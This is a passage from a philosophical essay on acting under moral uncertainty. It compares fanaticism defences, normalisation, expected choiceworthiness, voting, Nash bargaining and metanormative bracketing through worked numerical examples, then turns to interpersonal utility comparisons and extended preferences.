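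Risk weighting does not solve the problem. If she squares probabilities, as bundle B does, the moderate option wins in Baker's example, but the extreme view wins again once it assigns its favoured option a value above about 50 billion. She could round tiny probabilities down to zero, but then a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certain prize of a penny would count as a sure gain of a penny.

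She might instead convert every value into a utility that can't exceed 100. Baker uses the function

U(*x*) = 100 × tanh(*x* ÷ 100)

which hardly changes small values and flattens large ones. The moderate option then wins by 9.97 to about 5. Unfortunately, 10,000 and 100,000 both become 100. If a view with 49% credence has 100,000 at stake and a view with 51% credence has 10,000 at stake on the other side, the second view prevails, which seems wrong. She may also be unsure whether any such limit is appropriate. If she weighs that doubt by its stakes, the unlimited rule has far more at stake and fanaticism returns one level up.

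Another defence is to ignore possibilities that one knows to be false. People may know that a stranger who promises astronomical benefits in return for a wallet is lying, but Baker doubts that anyone has similar knowledge about moral views. On MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's view that choiceworthiness has a universal scale, every theory has an amplified copy on which all the stakes are, say, a billion times higher. The copy ranks every option in the same way and for the same reasons, so no argument about cases can refute it. Riedener thinks that two people who care about everything in the same proportions, one more intensely than the other, don't disagree about value. On his account, amplified copies differ only in how they weigh against other views, and his norms could make it unreasonable to believe in a hugely inflated one. His account doesn't help with theories whose ordinary content implies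 huge stakes, such as the total view applied to the distant future.

Normalisation prevents fanaticism, but Baker thinks its drawbacks outweigh this benefit. He imagines someone with equal credence in Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a joke religion that advises everyone to take it easy. She should surely spend more of her effort on the poor than on bowling, but normalisation gives the two views equal influence. Baker goes too far in calling the method entirely insensitive to stakes, because the broad version lets a view have more influence in the choices that matter most according to that view. But it still rules out the idea that one view has higher stakes overall, which is the idea behind his example.

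Makins's method avoids fanaticism for most people, since nobody has to want an option a million times more because a view values it a million times more. But someone whose desires did grow in that way would be no less fanatical under this method. Makins thinks such a person would have little to complain about, because the extreme desires would be her own.

### When bundles differ in structure

So far the donor has compared two expectations. Suppose she is instead unsure whether to accept A or B, which differ only in their decision rules. It isn't obvious that A and B measure value on the same scale, even though S is worth 100 on both, because R's value of 200 on A is an expectation and its value of 2 on B is a risk-weighted score.

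B's scores rank the options in the same order as their square roots, which are 10 for S and about 1.4 for R. On the original scores, S leads R by 98 on B, and the donor needs a credence of more than 49.5% in A to fund R. On the square roots, S leads by only 8.6, and the threshold falls to 7.9%. One good reason to use the original scores is that they give outcomes that are certain the same values on both bundles. But this doesn't show that losing 98 points to risk on B matters as much as gaining 98 beings in expectation on A. The average that ranked asking the oracle last for Rita, the woman with the sticker, depended on assuming this kind of equivalence without argument.

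Bundle D's value of 160.4 for R is already an average of the values on A and B, so it assumes an exchange rate between them. If the donor lists D as a third rival, A and B influence her choice twice, once directly and once through D.

Other views provide less information. Some only rank options, and some only divide them into permissible and impermissible. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* doubts that purely ordinal moral views are credible. Such a view could rank giving $5,000 to charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't represent the gap between the smaller donation and the bombing as much larger than the gap between the two donations. The paper suggests representing incomplete views by sets of functions, as one can for incomparable options. But if a view is only ordinal, the set includes functions with gaps of every size, and the decision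 rules that still apply exclude very little.

Tarsney considers three ways to combine views with different structures. The first adds structure to the sparser views, for example by scoring each option by how many others it beats, but this invents information the views don't contain. The second uses only the structure that all the views share, which discards information. The third combines similar views first, using everything they provide, and adds or removes structure only when combining the results. Tarsney tentatively prefers the third as the least bad.

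The order of these steps can decide the outcome. Suppose the donor has credence 0.3 in A, 0.3 in C and 0.4 in a bundle that only ranks S above R. If she uses only rankings from the start, S wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If she first averages A and C, with separate beings worth 1 on both, R scores 110 and S scores 100. Their combined credence of 0.6 then goes to R, which beats S by 0.6 to 0.4.

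## Rules for acting on several bundles at once

Even if the donor has put bundles A and C on a common scale, she still needs a metanormative rule to combine them, meaning a rule for choosing when one gives weight to several normative views or bundles. This rule is distinct from the decision rule inside each bundle. The decision rule in both A and C is to maximise expected utility, but that doesn't settle what the donor should do when A and C disagree.

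Her credences are still 0.45 in A and 0.55 in C. R is worth 200 on A and 20 on C, and S is worth 100 on both.

| Rule | Score of R | Score of S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the most credible view | 0.45 | 0.55 | S |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | 101 | 100 | R |
| Approval voting | 0.45 | 0.55 | S |
| Borda scoring | −0.1 | 0.1 | S |
| Weighted Nash bargain | – | – | R with probability 1.25%, otherwise S |

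The second row assumes that helping a separate being has the same value on both bundles. The last row assumes that she would help no one if the bundles did not "agree".

### Acting on the most credible view

A donor who acts on the view she finds most likely funds S, because C is the more credible bundle. Edward Gracely defended this rule because he thought it meaningless to compare how much an act matters on rival theories. If he is right, the rule has a great advantage in needing no shared unit.

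But the result depends on how the donor counts views. Suppose she splits C into two versions that differ only about whether insects matter, and gives each a credence of 0.275. A is now her most credible view, so she should fund R, even though the programmes don't affect insects and she is still 55% confident that a joined group is one subject. She can avoid this by choosing the option that is most likely to be best. S is best on both versions of C, so its probability of being best is still 0.55.

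Both rules ignore how a view ranks the options below its favourite. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues imagine a judge, Julia, who is very confident that a man on trial for murder is innocent. A crowd outside wants him convicted. If she acquits him, there will be a riot and several people will die, but a riot is much less likely if she calls for a retrial.

| Julia's view | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
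|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| Common sense | 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| Deontological | 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Under both rules, Julia should convict the defendant, even though she is 65% confident that convicting him is the worst option and certain that a retrial is either best or second best.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

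The rule behind the diner's sum multiplies an option's value on each view by the credence in that view, then adds the results. It is attractive mainly because it treats normative doubt the way expected utility theory treats doubt about facts, so a less credible view can determine the choice when more is at stake on it.

Some philosophers worry that this makes morality too demanding. If you have any credence in Peter Singer's argument that affluent people must give to the global poor, it may seem that you should give, because giving is permissible on every view and keeping the money might be gravely wrong. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this reasoning leaves out a third possibility, that Singer is wrong and you have better reason to spend the money on yourself or your family.

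They estimate that saving a child's life costs about $3,200. On ordinary moral views, it would be wrong to refuse to spend that much to save a drowning child, and they think it would still be wrong if the money bought only a one in ten chance of rescue. They are much less sure about a one in a hundred chance. So the stakes seem to be at least ten times as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times. Someone with 10% credence in his view should therefore give, while someone with less than 1% may keep the money. These figures are rough, but they show that the rule doesn't require people to act on every slight moral doubt.

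The rule's result can depend on the choice of shared unit. In the donor's case, R wins by one point, and only because of that choice. The rule is also vulnerable to fanaticism, and it can't use a view that ranks options without indicating how far apart they are.

### Voting

Approval voting, which Lee Elkin has proposed for normative uncertainty, scores each option by the total credence in views that permit it. If each bundle permits only its best option, R gets 0.45 and S gets 0.55.

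The rule works well when some views are indifferent between the options, because the other views can then decide the choice. If you have credence 0.9 in a view that permits two options and 0.1 in a view that permits only one of them, the rule selects the option that both views permit, since it has a total credence of 1 rather than 0.9. However, the rule ignores stakes. It implies that a diner who is 90% confident that shrimp barely matter should order them, however terrible that would be if she were wrong.

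Borda scoring uses each view's whole ranking. An option's score on a view is the number of options the view ranks below it, minus the number it ranks above it. The option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the credence in that view. With only R and S available, R scores 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × (−1) = −0.1 and S scores 0.1. In Julia's case, a retrial scores 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.6, so she should call for a retrial.

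MacAskill and colleagues reject rules that compare options two at a time and always choose the one that beats every other, if there is one, because such rules can give perverse results in response to new arguments. In their example, Jane is a military commander who has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction, bomb an ammunition factory, travel moderately armed, or arm her soldiers heavily. She has credence in five moral views.

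One pairwise rule picks the option whose largest defeat is smallest. Under this rule, Jane should at first arm her soldiers heavily. She then hears good arguments for a strict view that forbids killing civilians as a means to an end, and raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4. The rule's recommendation is now to bomb the factory, even though the strict view ranks that below heavy arms. Hervé Moulin proved that every rule that always picks the pairwise winner has this kind of defect. Borda scoring does not, and the same change in credence moves its recommendation from bombing the hospital, which the strict view ranks last, to heavy arms, which it ranks second.

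Borda scoring has its own defect because it depends on how one counts *options*. Suppose the donor can also fund R through a bank that charges a small fee. This option, R′, is slightly worse than R on both bundles, so she would never choose it.

| Option | Score on A | Score on C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| R′ | 0 | −2 | −1.1 |
| S | −2 | 2 | 0.2 |

R now wins because the extra option increased its lead on A, where R′ ranks between the other two, but left the gap on C unchanged. Discovering a more expensive way to pay one of two charities should not change anyone's mind about them. MacAskill and colleagues propose the Borda rule for views that supply only rankings. A and C also supply numbers, so the donor has little reason to use it.

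### Bargaining between bundles

In bargaining theory, two or more people can gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, put moral theories in the place of the people. The donor has to specify a fallback, which is the result if the bargaining fails, and then choose the option or lottery that maximises

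(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × …

where *u* is the value of the option on each view, *d* is the value of the fallback on that view, and *p* is the credence in the view. This is a weighted form of John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem.

Suppose the fallback is to help no one, which is worth 0 on both bundles. If the donor chooses R with probability *x* and S otherwise, her lottery is worth 100 + 100*x* on A and 100 − 80*x* on C. She has to maximise

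(100 + 100*x*)^0.45 × (100 − 80*x*)^0.55

The logarithm of this product is largest where the product is, and is easier to work with. Setting its derivative to zero gives

0.45 × 100 ÷ (100 + 100*x*) = 0.55 × 80 ÷ (100 − 80*x*)

which simplifies to

0.45 × (1 − 0.8*x*) = 0.44 × (1 + *x*)

so 0.01 = 0.8*x*, and *x* = 0.0125. She should choose R with probability 1.25%. The lottery is worth 101.25 on A and 99 on C.

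A geometric result from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt confirms this. We can plot the values of R and S on a graph with one axis for each bundle, then extend the line through them until each end reaches the fallback value on one bundle. One end is worth 225 on A and 0 on C, and the other is worth 0 on A and 180 on C. A lottery that selects each bundle's better end with a probability equal to the credence in that bundle is worth 0.45 × 225 = 101.25 on A and 0.55 × 180 = 99 on C, which are the values of the bargain. If that point lay beyond R or S, the donor would choose whichever of the two was nearer.

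More generally, if her credence in A is *c*, then under the bargain she should choose R with probability 2.25*c* − 1 when *c* is between 44.4% and 88.9%. Below that range she should fund S outright, and above it she should fund R outright. Expected choiceworthiness gave the same two thresholds, one when the shared unit matched separate beings and the other when it matched joined groups.

The rule needs no exchange rate between bundles. Doubling every value on A, including the fallback's, multiplies every option's product by the same number, leaving the best option unchanged. Splitting a view into identical copies doesn't change the best option either, since *y*^0.3 × *y*^0.25 = *y*^0.55. The rule also tends to favour compromises. If three options are worth 1, 0.7 and 0 on one view and 0, 0.7 and 1 on the other, and the fallback is worth 0 on both, the middle option wins whenever both credences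 are between 0.3 and 0.7.

But the donor now has to find a fallback instead of an exchange rate. For real negotiators, the fallback is what will happen if they fail to agree, but nothing comparable happens when a person fails to combine her bundles. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider doing nothing, acting on non-moral preferences, and a hypothetical outcome that is as bad on each view as the worst available option. If R and S are the only options, this last fallback is worth 100 on A and 20 on C, and the donor should choose R with probability 45%. Adding "help no one" as an option lowers the fallback to 0 on both bundles and the probability to 1.25%, even though both bundles rank the new option last. She can prevent this by ignoring, when she sets the fallback, any option that is worse than another on every view, but then the probability stays at 45%.

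A more serious problem is that the result can depend on whether a person considers her decisions separately or together. For example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of extinction or to homeless people. She has credence 0.5 in each of two views.

| Combined choice | Total utilitarian view | Common-sense view |
|---|---|---|
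| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate bargains, with the worst available values as the fallback, she should toss a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and her plan has an expected value of 0 on both views. If she treats them as one bargain, she lets two die and reduces the risk of extinction. This plan is worth 9 on both views because she follows each view on the issue that matters more under it. The joint bargain is clearly better, but nobody can bargain over all the decisions of a lifetime at once, and there is no natural point at which to stop adding decisions to the bargain.

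Many people also find it odd to settle moral doubt with a lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who doesn't know whether to give his charitable budget to the poor or to animals and feels drawn to splitting it. If each extra pound does as much good as the last, maximising expected choiceworthiness usually means giving everything to one cause. Under the Nash rule, he can split the money, but it is equally good to give the whole sum to one cause chosen at random, with probabilities that match the split. People who want to split their donations rarely think such a lottery would be just as good.

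Other forms of bargaining divide resources first. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores a version in which each theory's representative receives resources in proportion to one's credence in the theory and can then bargain with the others. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a similar case, in which a woman divides her donations by credence, giving 60% to global health. If the donor could fund parts of R and S, she would first allot 45% of her money to A and 55% to C. Dividing the money is easier to accept than a lottery, but some choices, such as whether to have a child, can't be divided.

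In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one way of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they leave open which is better.

### When one view cannot compare the options

All these rules assume that every view at least ranks the options. Suppose the donor divides her credence between C and a cautious version of A, on which R's chance of success is between 0.1% and 5% and one option is better than another only if it does better across the whole range. On this version of A, R is worth between 80 less and 900 more than S, so the two are incomparable. On C, R is worth 80 less than S.

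If the donor has credence 0.6 in the cautious version, R's expected lead is between

0.6 × (−80) + 0.4 × (−80) = −80

and

0.6 × 900 + 0.4 × (−80) = 508

She still can't rank the options. C clearly favours S and the other view favours neither, yet their average favours neither. MacAskill calls this infectious incomparability. She could still rank the options if she had only a small credence in the cautious version. At 5%, R's lead is between −80 and −31, so she can fund S. At about 8%, she can no longer rank them.

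Even a tiny credence in a more extreme view can be enough to block a conclusion. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.99% certain of utilitarianism and can either save a hundred lives or prevent one person's headache. She gives the remaining 0.01% to a view on which benefits to different people can never be compared. Any numbers for the two benefits would fit that view, including some on which preventing the headache is a trillion times better. If she has to allow for all of them, she can't conclude that she should save the lives.

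They reply that such numbers have no common unit with utilitarianism, so she should use variance normalisation to give the two views equal influence before averaging them by credence. The strange view then has too little credence to change the result. But this works only when the view that can't compare the options has less than half the credence. After normalisation, the way of filling in its numbers that most favours the headache does so by about as much as utilitarianism favours the lives, so the view with more credence determines the result. DiGiovanni thinks a view on which we can't compare the long-run effects of our actions deserves a high credence, and so needs another solution.

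### Metanormative bracketing

DiGiovanni's solution, metanormative bracketing, is to set aside the views that prevent a comparison and decide using the others. He illustrates it with the choice about whether to kick a puppy, and gives weight to three views:

- an impartial view with weight 0.9, which counts all effects, uses a range of probabilities and prefers an action only if it is better on every one of them
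- a similar view with weight 0.05, which ignores effects one has no clue about and therefore counts only the harm to the puppy
- the view that one should follow one's conscience, also with weight 0.05

Kicking the puppy lowers its welfare by 1 unit. The kick might also shock a bystander into AI safety work that raises or lowers the risk of human extinction, and DiGiovanni allows any probability from 0.2 to 0.7 that such work raises the risk. Suppose the chance of shocking the bystander, multiplied by the value at stake, is 100. Kicking the puppy then has a total value between −1 − 0.4 × 100 = −41 and −1 + 0.6 × 100 = 59, so on the impartial view it is incomparable with leaving the puppy alone. Adding the second view gives a weighted total between −36.95 and 53.05, which still includes negative and positive values, so the two options remain incomparable.

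The procedure has five steps.

1. **Find the bracket-sets.** For each pair of options, take every possible group of views and combine its members using some ordinary rule, such as expected choiceworthiness. A group is a bracket-set if the result can compare the two options. For the puppy, the bracket-sets are the second view alone, conscience alone, and the two together.
2. **Keep the maximal ones.** A bracket-set is maximal if no larger bracket-set contains it. Here only the pair is maximal. Adding the impartial view to it would make the options incomparable again.
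3. **Look for dominance.** One option dominates another if it is better on every maximal bracket-set for that pair. Leaving the puppy alone dominates kicking it.
4. **Remove covered options.** One option covers another if it dominates that option and also dominates everything that option dominates. Kicking the puppy is covered, so one shouldn't do it.
5. **Score the rest.** If several options remain, and each pair has a single maximal bracket-set that yields a difference on a common scale, add up each option's leads and deficits against the others. Where a lead is a range, use its lowest value. The highest total wins.

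The last two steps are needed because dominance can be cyclic. In the next example, *s* is the probability of some event and could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | View 1 (weight 0.01) | View 2 (weight 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 1 + 2,000*s* |
| L | 0.6 | 2,001 − 2,000*s* |
| M | 0 | 1,002 + 2,000*s* |

View 2 doesn't rank K against L, or L against M, because the order depends on *s*. Only View 1 therefore counts for those pairs, and K beats L by 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 while L beats M by 0.006. View 2 does rank M above K, by 1,001 whatever *s* is, so M beats K by about 991 with both views included. Each option dominates one other, so none is covered, and removing every dominated option would leave nothing to choose. The final scores are about −991 for K, 0.002 for L and 991 for M. M wins, as it should, because the other two victories are so slight. This answers MacAskill's earlier objection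 that rules which use other views to break ties ignore stakes when there are more than two options.

DiGiovanni argues that a view that can't compare two options should have no influence on the choice between them, because it gives no grounds for complaint whichever one you choose. One might object that such a view gives you an *indeterminate* reason, which is different from no reason. The difference matters when a view can almost compare the options. Suppose that on a view with weight 0.9, S is better than R by somewhere between 1 and 1,000, while on a view with weight 0.1, R is better by 5. Together they favour S. If the range is extended slightly, so that on the first view R might be better by 1, that view can no longer compare the options. The procedure then sets it aside and the donor funds R. A tiny change at one end of the range has removed the influence of a view that has nine times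 the weight of the other and on which S might be better by almost 1,000.

Bracketing also treats normative and factual uncertainty differently. One reader of DiGiovanni's essay imagines someone who accepts a single set of standards but is unsure whether their influence on the world fades after a century. If it does, they can choose by near-term effects, but otherwise they are clueless. Because this uncertainty is factual, bracketing doesn't let them set aside the possibility that leaves them clueless. DiGiovanni accepts that it is fair to be somewhat suspicious of giving normative views this special status. But he argues that we already reason about normative uncertainty by asking what follows from each view and then combining the answers, so views are the natural things to set aside.

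The procedure also doesn't remove the need for a common scale. Some of the remaining views might use precise probabilities about the distant future and put astronomical amounts of welfare at stake, and these views could then determine every choice. DiGiovanni thinks they shouldn't, because the figures rest on weak reasons. He compares a 50% credence that a fair-looking coin will land heads with a 50% credence that AI will disempower humanity. The grounds for the first are much stronger. Weak grounds may be a reason to trust such views less, but he wants them to affect the size of the stakes even after the weights are settled. He offers no formula for this.

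### Where to divide a bundle

Kuutti Lappalainen devised a case in which the result of bracketing depends on how a person describes her opinions. Elena, an engineer, has found a dangerous flaw in a product. Leaking it to the press would have the best consequences but would be disloyal, so she considers reporting it internally. She gives weight 0.6 to a mildly partial form of consequentialism and 0.4 to virtue ethics. But she could also divide each view in two.

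| View | Weight | Lead of leaking over reporting | Weighted lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Two views* | | | |
| Mildly partial consequentialism | 0.6 | 45 to 200 | 27 to 120 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.4 | −70 | −28 |
| *Four views* | | | |
| Impartial consequentialism | 0.3 | 100 to 300 | 30 to 90 |
| Partial consequentialism | 0.3 | −10 to 100 | −3 to 30 |
| Virtue ethics stressing honesty | 0.2 | −40 | −8 |
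| Virtue ethics stressing loyalty | 0.2 | −100 | −20 |

The total is between −1 and 92 on both descriptions, so the options are incomparable under expected choiceworthiness. With two views, each is a maximal bracket-set by itself. Consequentialism favours leaking and virtue ethics favours reporting, so Elena may do either.

With four views, Elena can leave out one at a time. Leaking leads by 19 to 112 without the loyalty view, by 7 to 100 without the honesty view, and by 2 to 62 without partial consequentialism. Without impartial consequentialism, its lead is between −31 and 2, so the remaining three views can't compare the options. The three groups that can compare them all favour leaking, so she must leak. The two virtue views alone would still favour reporting, but they no longer form a *maximal* bracket-set, because she can add impartial consequentialism and still compare the options.

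Elena's opinions haven't changed. DiGiovanni leaves open how serious this problem is in general, but argues that it doesn't affect obviously immoral acts. Views that condemn kicking a puppy should outweigh any that recommend it, however one divides the views. This seems right, but people rarely need a theory of normative uncertainty to judge such acts.

The problem is worse for someone who weighs bundles, because each bundle has four parts where she could draw the line between views. If the donor is torn between two utility functions, two ontologies, two decision rules and two sets of idealisation preferences, she has up to sixteen complete bundles. She could also describe herself as having two views that differ in ontology, each with some internal doubt about risk and reflection, or two views that differ in decision rule. These descriptions can all fit the same credences, but they can differ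 in which view is most credible and in which considerations belong to the views that bracketing sets aside.

Always using the finest division may not be a solution, because there may not be a finest division. A specification of bundle C includes how much helping a group matters compared with helping a separate being, and that ratio can take any value. The donor could even divide the cautious version of A into a separate view for each probability in its range, each of which could compare R with S. But she would need a weight for each view, and people adopt ranges of probabilities because they think their evidence doesn't justify such weights.

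A more sensible rule would require the parts of a view to belong together. Another of DiGiovanni's readers describes people who agree about everything but group their opinions differently. One puts all the views on which the long-term effects of helping animals matter into a single clueless view, sets it aside and helps the animals. Another keeps separate one long-term view on which helping would be bad, puts everything else into a clueless view, sets that aside and doesn't help. Only the first grouping is based on shared standards, which is a reason to reject the second. This test doesn't help Elena, because both of her descriptions consist of recognisable moral views.

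Expected choiceworthiness avoids the difficulty when the values of the parts average out to the value of the whole, as they do in Elena's case. The Nash rule also avoids it if the parts are identical copies, but not always if they differ. This gives expected choiceworthiness a considerable advantage when the donor can find a shared unit and all her bundles can compare the options.

### How much the choice of rule matters in practice

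R and S are artificial, so they don't show whether sensible rules would agree about most real decisions. Davis (2025), in *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments*, tested this with a tool from the research organisation Rethink Priorities that represents a person's moral views as a parliament and uses various rules to divide a charitable budget. Davis entered nine hypothetical projects, three each from global health and development, animal welfare, and the reduction of global catastrophic risks. In one run he gave equal credence to every moral theory in the tool. In others he left out Nietzscheanism, kept only consequentialist theories, or spread credence unevenly over popular theories.

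With the same moral credences and facts, any one of the three causes could receive at least 75% of the budget, and sometimes nearly all of it, depending on the rule. Davis then added a tenth project aimed at reducing the worst pest-control practices. With only consequentialist theories included, this changed the other results slightly but the Borda results substantially, much as adding R′ changed the donor's Borda scores.

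This is good evidence that the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of moral theory. It isn't evidence that all the rules are equally good, and someone who rejects Borda scoring because of cases like R′ has no reason to worry about how it allocates the money. Giving every theory equal credence also depends on how the tool's designers divided the theories, so Elena's problem affects the results too. The rules also leave some choices open. Approval voting, for example, requires a threshold for how close a budget must be to a theory's ideal to count as approved by that theory, and Davis sees no natural place to set one.

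Davis concludes that nobody should be very confident that any one of these causes is best. He considers even a compelling argument for expected choiceworthiness weaker evidence than a single randomised trial in social science, which careful donors already treat with suspicion. He thinks this favours spreading money across causes, but doesn't try to prove it. He still thinks any reasonable rule should rank a charity below another that achieves the same results for less money.

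One commenter thought Davis had underestimated the uncertainty. The commenter was certain of a form of hedonistic utilitarianism that maximises expected total welfare, so he didn't need rules for combining moral theories. He still couldn't say whether saving human lives was good overall, because it affects enormous numbers of nematodes, mites and springtails in the soil, and he put the probability that their lives are bad at between 55% and 59%. If his numbers are right, a donor who settles on a theory and a rule may still be almost as unsure as before.

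Davis suggested to Gloor that even if there are no independent moral facts, people would still need something like these rules to settle disputes between different people and belief systems. Gloor agreed that bargaining works well for resolving uncertainty about values, but denied that everyone is so uncertain. He argued that people who have thought hard about whether it is good to create happy lives, and have reached a firm conviction, aren't necessarily imprudent to act on it.

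## Comparing how much is at stake for different people

The Nash rule can settle a dispute between two people, as it can between two bundles, without anyone working out who has more to gain, but people often want to know who does. Suppose Ana and Ben have inherited a cottage, only one of them can live in it, and their aunt has to choose. Ana's utility function assigns 10 to living there and 0 to not living there, while Ben's assigns 6 and 0. The aunt can't conclude that the cottage matters more to Ana, because each utility function has its own arbitrary unit. She needs an interpersonal comparison, which compares how much is at stake for each person.

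Such comparisons can be about levels or units, as Greaves and Lederman (2016) explain in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*. Level comparisons are about how well off people are, and unit comparisons are about how much they gain or lose. "Ana is better off in her flat than Ben is in his" compares levels, while "Ana would gain more from the cottage than Ben would" compares units. Some comparisons of each kind seem obviously true. Most people today are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome, and someone who gives $5 towards a mosquito net loses far less than the child who sleeps under it can expect to gain.

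### Two people and two theories

One person's choices between gambles can show how the gaps between outcomes compare for that person. *Utility Comparisons Naturalized* (Vlaovic 2006) gives the example of someone who is indifferent between tea for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of coffee and a 10% chance of lemonade. On her scale, tea is nine tenths of the way from lemonade to coffee. But her choices don't show whether the distance from lemonade to coffee is large or small compared with anyone else's. The economist Stanley Jevons argued in the nineteenth century that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, but if it were more sensitive to everything in the same ratio, nobody could find out.

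In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) sets out which comparisons still hold under different changes of scale. Three of these changes matter most here.

| Permitted change to person *i*'s utility function | Comparisons of gains | Comparisons of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Own unit and own zero: *k*ᵢ*U*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ | Lost | Lost |
| Shared unit, own zero: *kU*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ | Kept | Lost |
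| Shared unit and shared zero: *kU*ᵢ + *c* | Kept | Kept |

The aunt starts in the top row, as the donor did with bundles A and C. She has to reach the second row to compare what Ana and Ben would gain.

Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, show that the two problems share a mathematical form. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both studied what a person would choose for a society if she didn't know who in it she would be. If she might turn out to be either Ana or Ben, she doesn't know which values she will have, much as the donor doesn't know which values are correct. Either of them could score an option *x* by

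W(*x*) = the sum, over all *i*, of *p*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ(*x*)

For the donor, this is expected choiceworthiness, with *p*ᵢ as her credence in view *i*. For the person who might be Ana or Ben, *p*ᵢ is her chance of being person *i* and *v*ᵢ(*x*) is the value of *x* to that person. Harsanyi thought this person should maximise an average of this kind, while Rawls thought she should make the worst result as good as possible. Dietrich and Jabarian point out that their debate can also be read as one about metanormative rules.

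The weights have different sources, though. Harsanyi was mainly interested in the case where the aunt has the same chance of being each person, because he wanted her choice to be impartial. She shouldn't give Ben less weight because she finds his tastes odd. The donor's weights are credences, which don't have to be equal, so the donor can give a view 5% because the arguments for it are poor.

Harsanyi also averaged utilities inferred from people's choices among gambles. Dietrich and Jabarian deny that these utilities must measure how good things are for someone, so his average can differ from an average of value. The result also depends on whose attitude to risk we apply. Suppose Ana and Ben are both cautious, and each values an even chance of 4 or 0 at only 1. Plan 1 gives Ana 4 and Ben 0. Plan 2 tosses a single coin and gives them both 4 or both 0. Someone who is equally likely to be Ana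 or Ben could average what each plan is worth to them, which gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 for Plan 1 and 1 for Plan 2. But she could instead value both plans at 1, because each gives her an even chance of 4 or 0, and both Ana and Ben would value that chance at 1. Dietrich and Jabarian use the same figures for someone torn between two cautious moral views, and they don't settle which method is right.

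A more basic difference is that at most one of two rival views is correct, whereas Ana and Ben both exist. If bundle A is right, the donor needn't regret what she would have lost according to C, but whoever doesn't get the cottage still goes without it. The donor could also set her exchange rate by asking which of her opinions she had reason to revise. The aunt can't do this, because Ben's utility function isn't a revision of Ana's. On the other hand, the aunt can use evidence from people's faces, habits and brains, and the donor has no evidence of this kind about moral theories.

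### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi's solution uses what he called extended preferences. An ordinary preference compares living in the cottage with not living there. An extended preference might compare being Ana, with Ana's tastes, in the cottage with being Ben, with Ben's tastes, in his flat. If everyone preferred the first, that would support a level comparison between Ana and Ben. Preferences among gambles over such lives would supply a shared unit, just as the gamble on coffee and lemonade gave a unit for one person.

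Greaves and Lederman argue that it makes sense to prefer being someone else, even though Ana could never have been Ben. They use John Perry's example of a shopper who knows that someone in the supermarket is spilling sugar but doesn't realise that he is the one doing it. When he realises, he learns something about *himself*, which is different from learning that a man called John Perry is making a mess. Preferences can be about oneself in the same way. One can represent them as a ranking of pairs (*x*, *i*), where *x* is a complete way the world could be and *i* is the person one is in it. The aunt doesn't have to forget who she is to have such preferences, just as a sick man can wish he were well while knowing he is ill.

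In *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* (2014), Matthew Adler defends a version of Harsanyi's idea that treats a preference for being one person rather than another as a judgement about who is better off. Greaves and Lederman object that this abandons the original aim, because Harsanyi's followers wanted preferences to *make* comparisons true, and a judgement that Ana is better off can't make it true that she is.

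### Whether everyone would agree

The aunt's extended preferences might reflect only her own character. Harsanyi argued that everyone would have the same extended preferences if the lives were described fully enough. One person may prefer an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, and another a quiet life with a taste for quiet. But their preferences have causes, such as genes and upbringing, and anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences. Harsanyi therefore proposed adding these causes to the description of each life. He thought people would then rank the lives alike, because the descriptions would include everything that could explain a disagreement.

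Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, replies that the argument confuses what produces a preference with what the preference is about. In one of his examples, a person's age *t* affects how she weighs comfort *c* against excitement *e*:

U = (*t*/100) × log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) × log *e*

Suppose she has 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, whose logarithms to base 10 are 2 and 1. U is then 1.2 at age 20 and 1.5 at age 50, but this doesn't mean that she would like to be 50. Dividing U by *t*/100 leaves her preferences at each age unchanged, because it divides the utility of every option at that age by the same number. But the new figures are 6 at age 20 and 3 at age 50. Age is a cause of her preferences here, and neither formula contains any information about whether she likes being old.

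Harsanyi's universal formula has the same limitation. It may correctly predict the preferences that any set of causes would produce, but this gives one ranking of lives for each set of causes, not a single ranking for everyone. Broome would rather be an academic than a financial adviser because he values adding to knowledge. He knows that if he had the adviser's background, he wouldn't care much about knowledge. But including that background in the description of the adviser's life doesn't make it part of his own, so he still prefers his life and the adviser presumably prefers hers.

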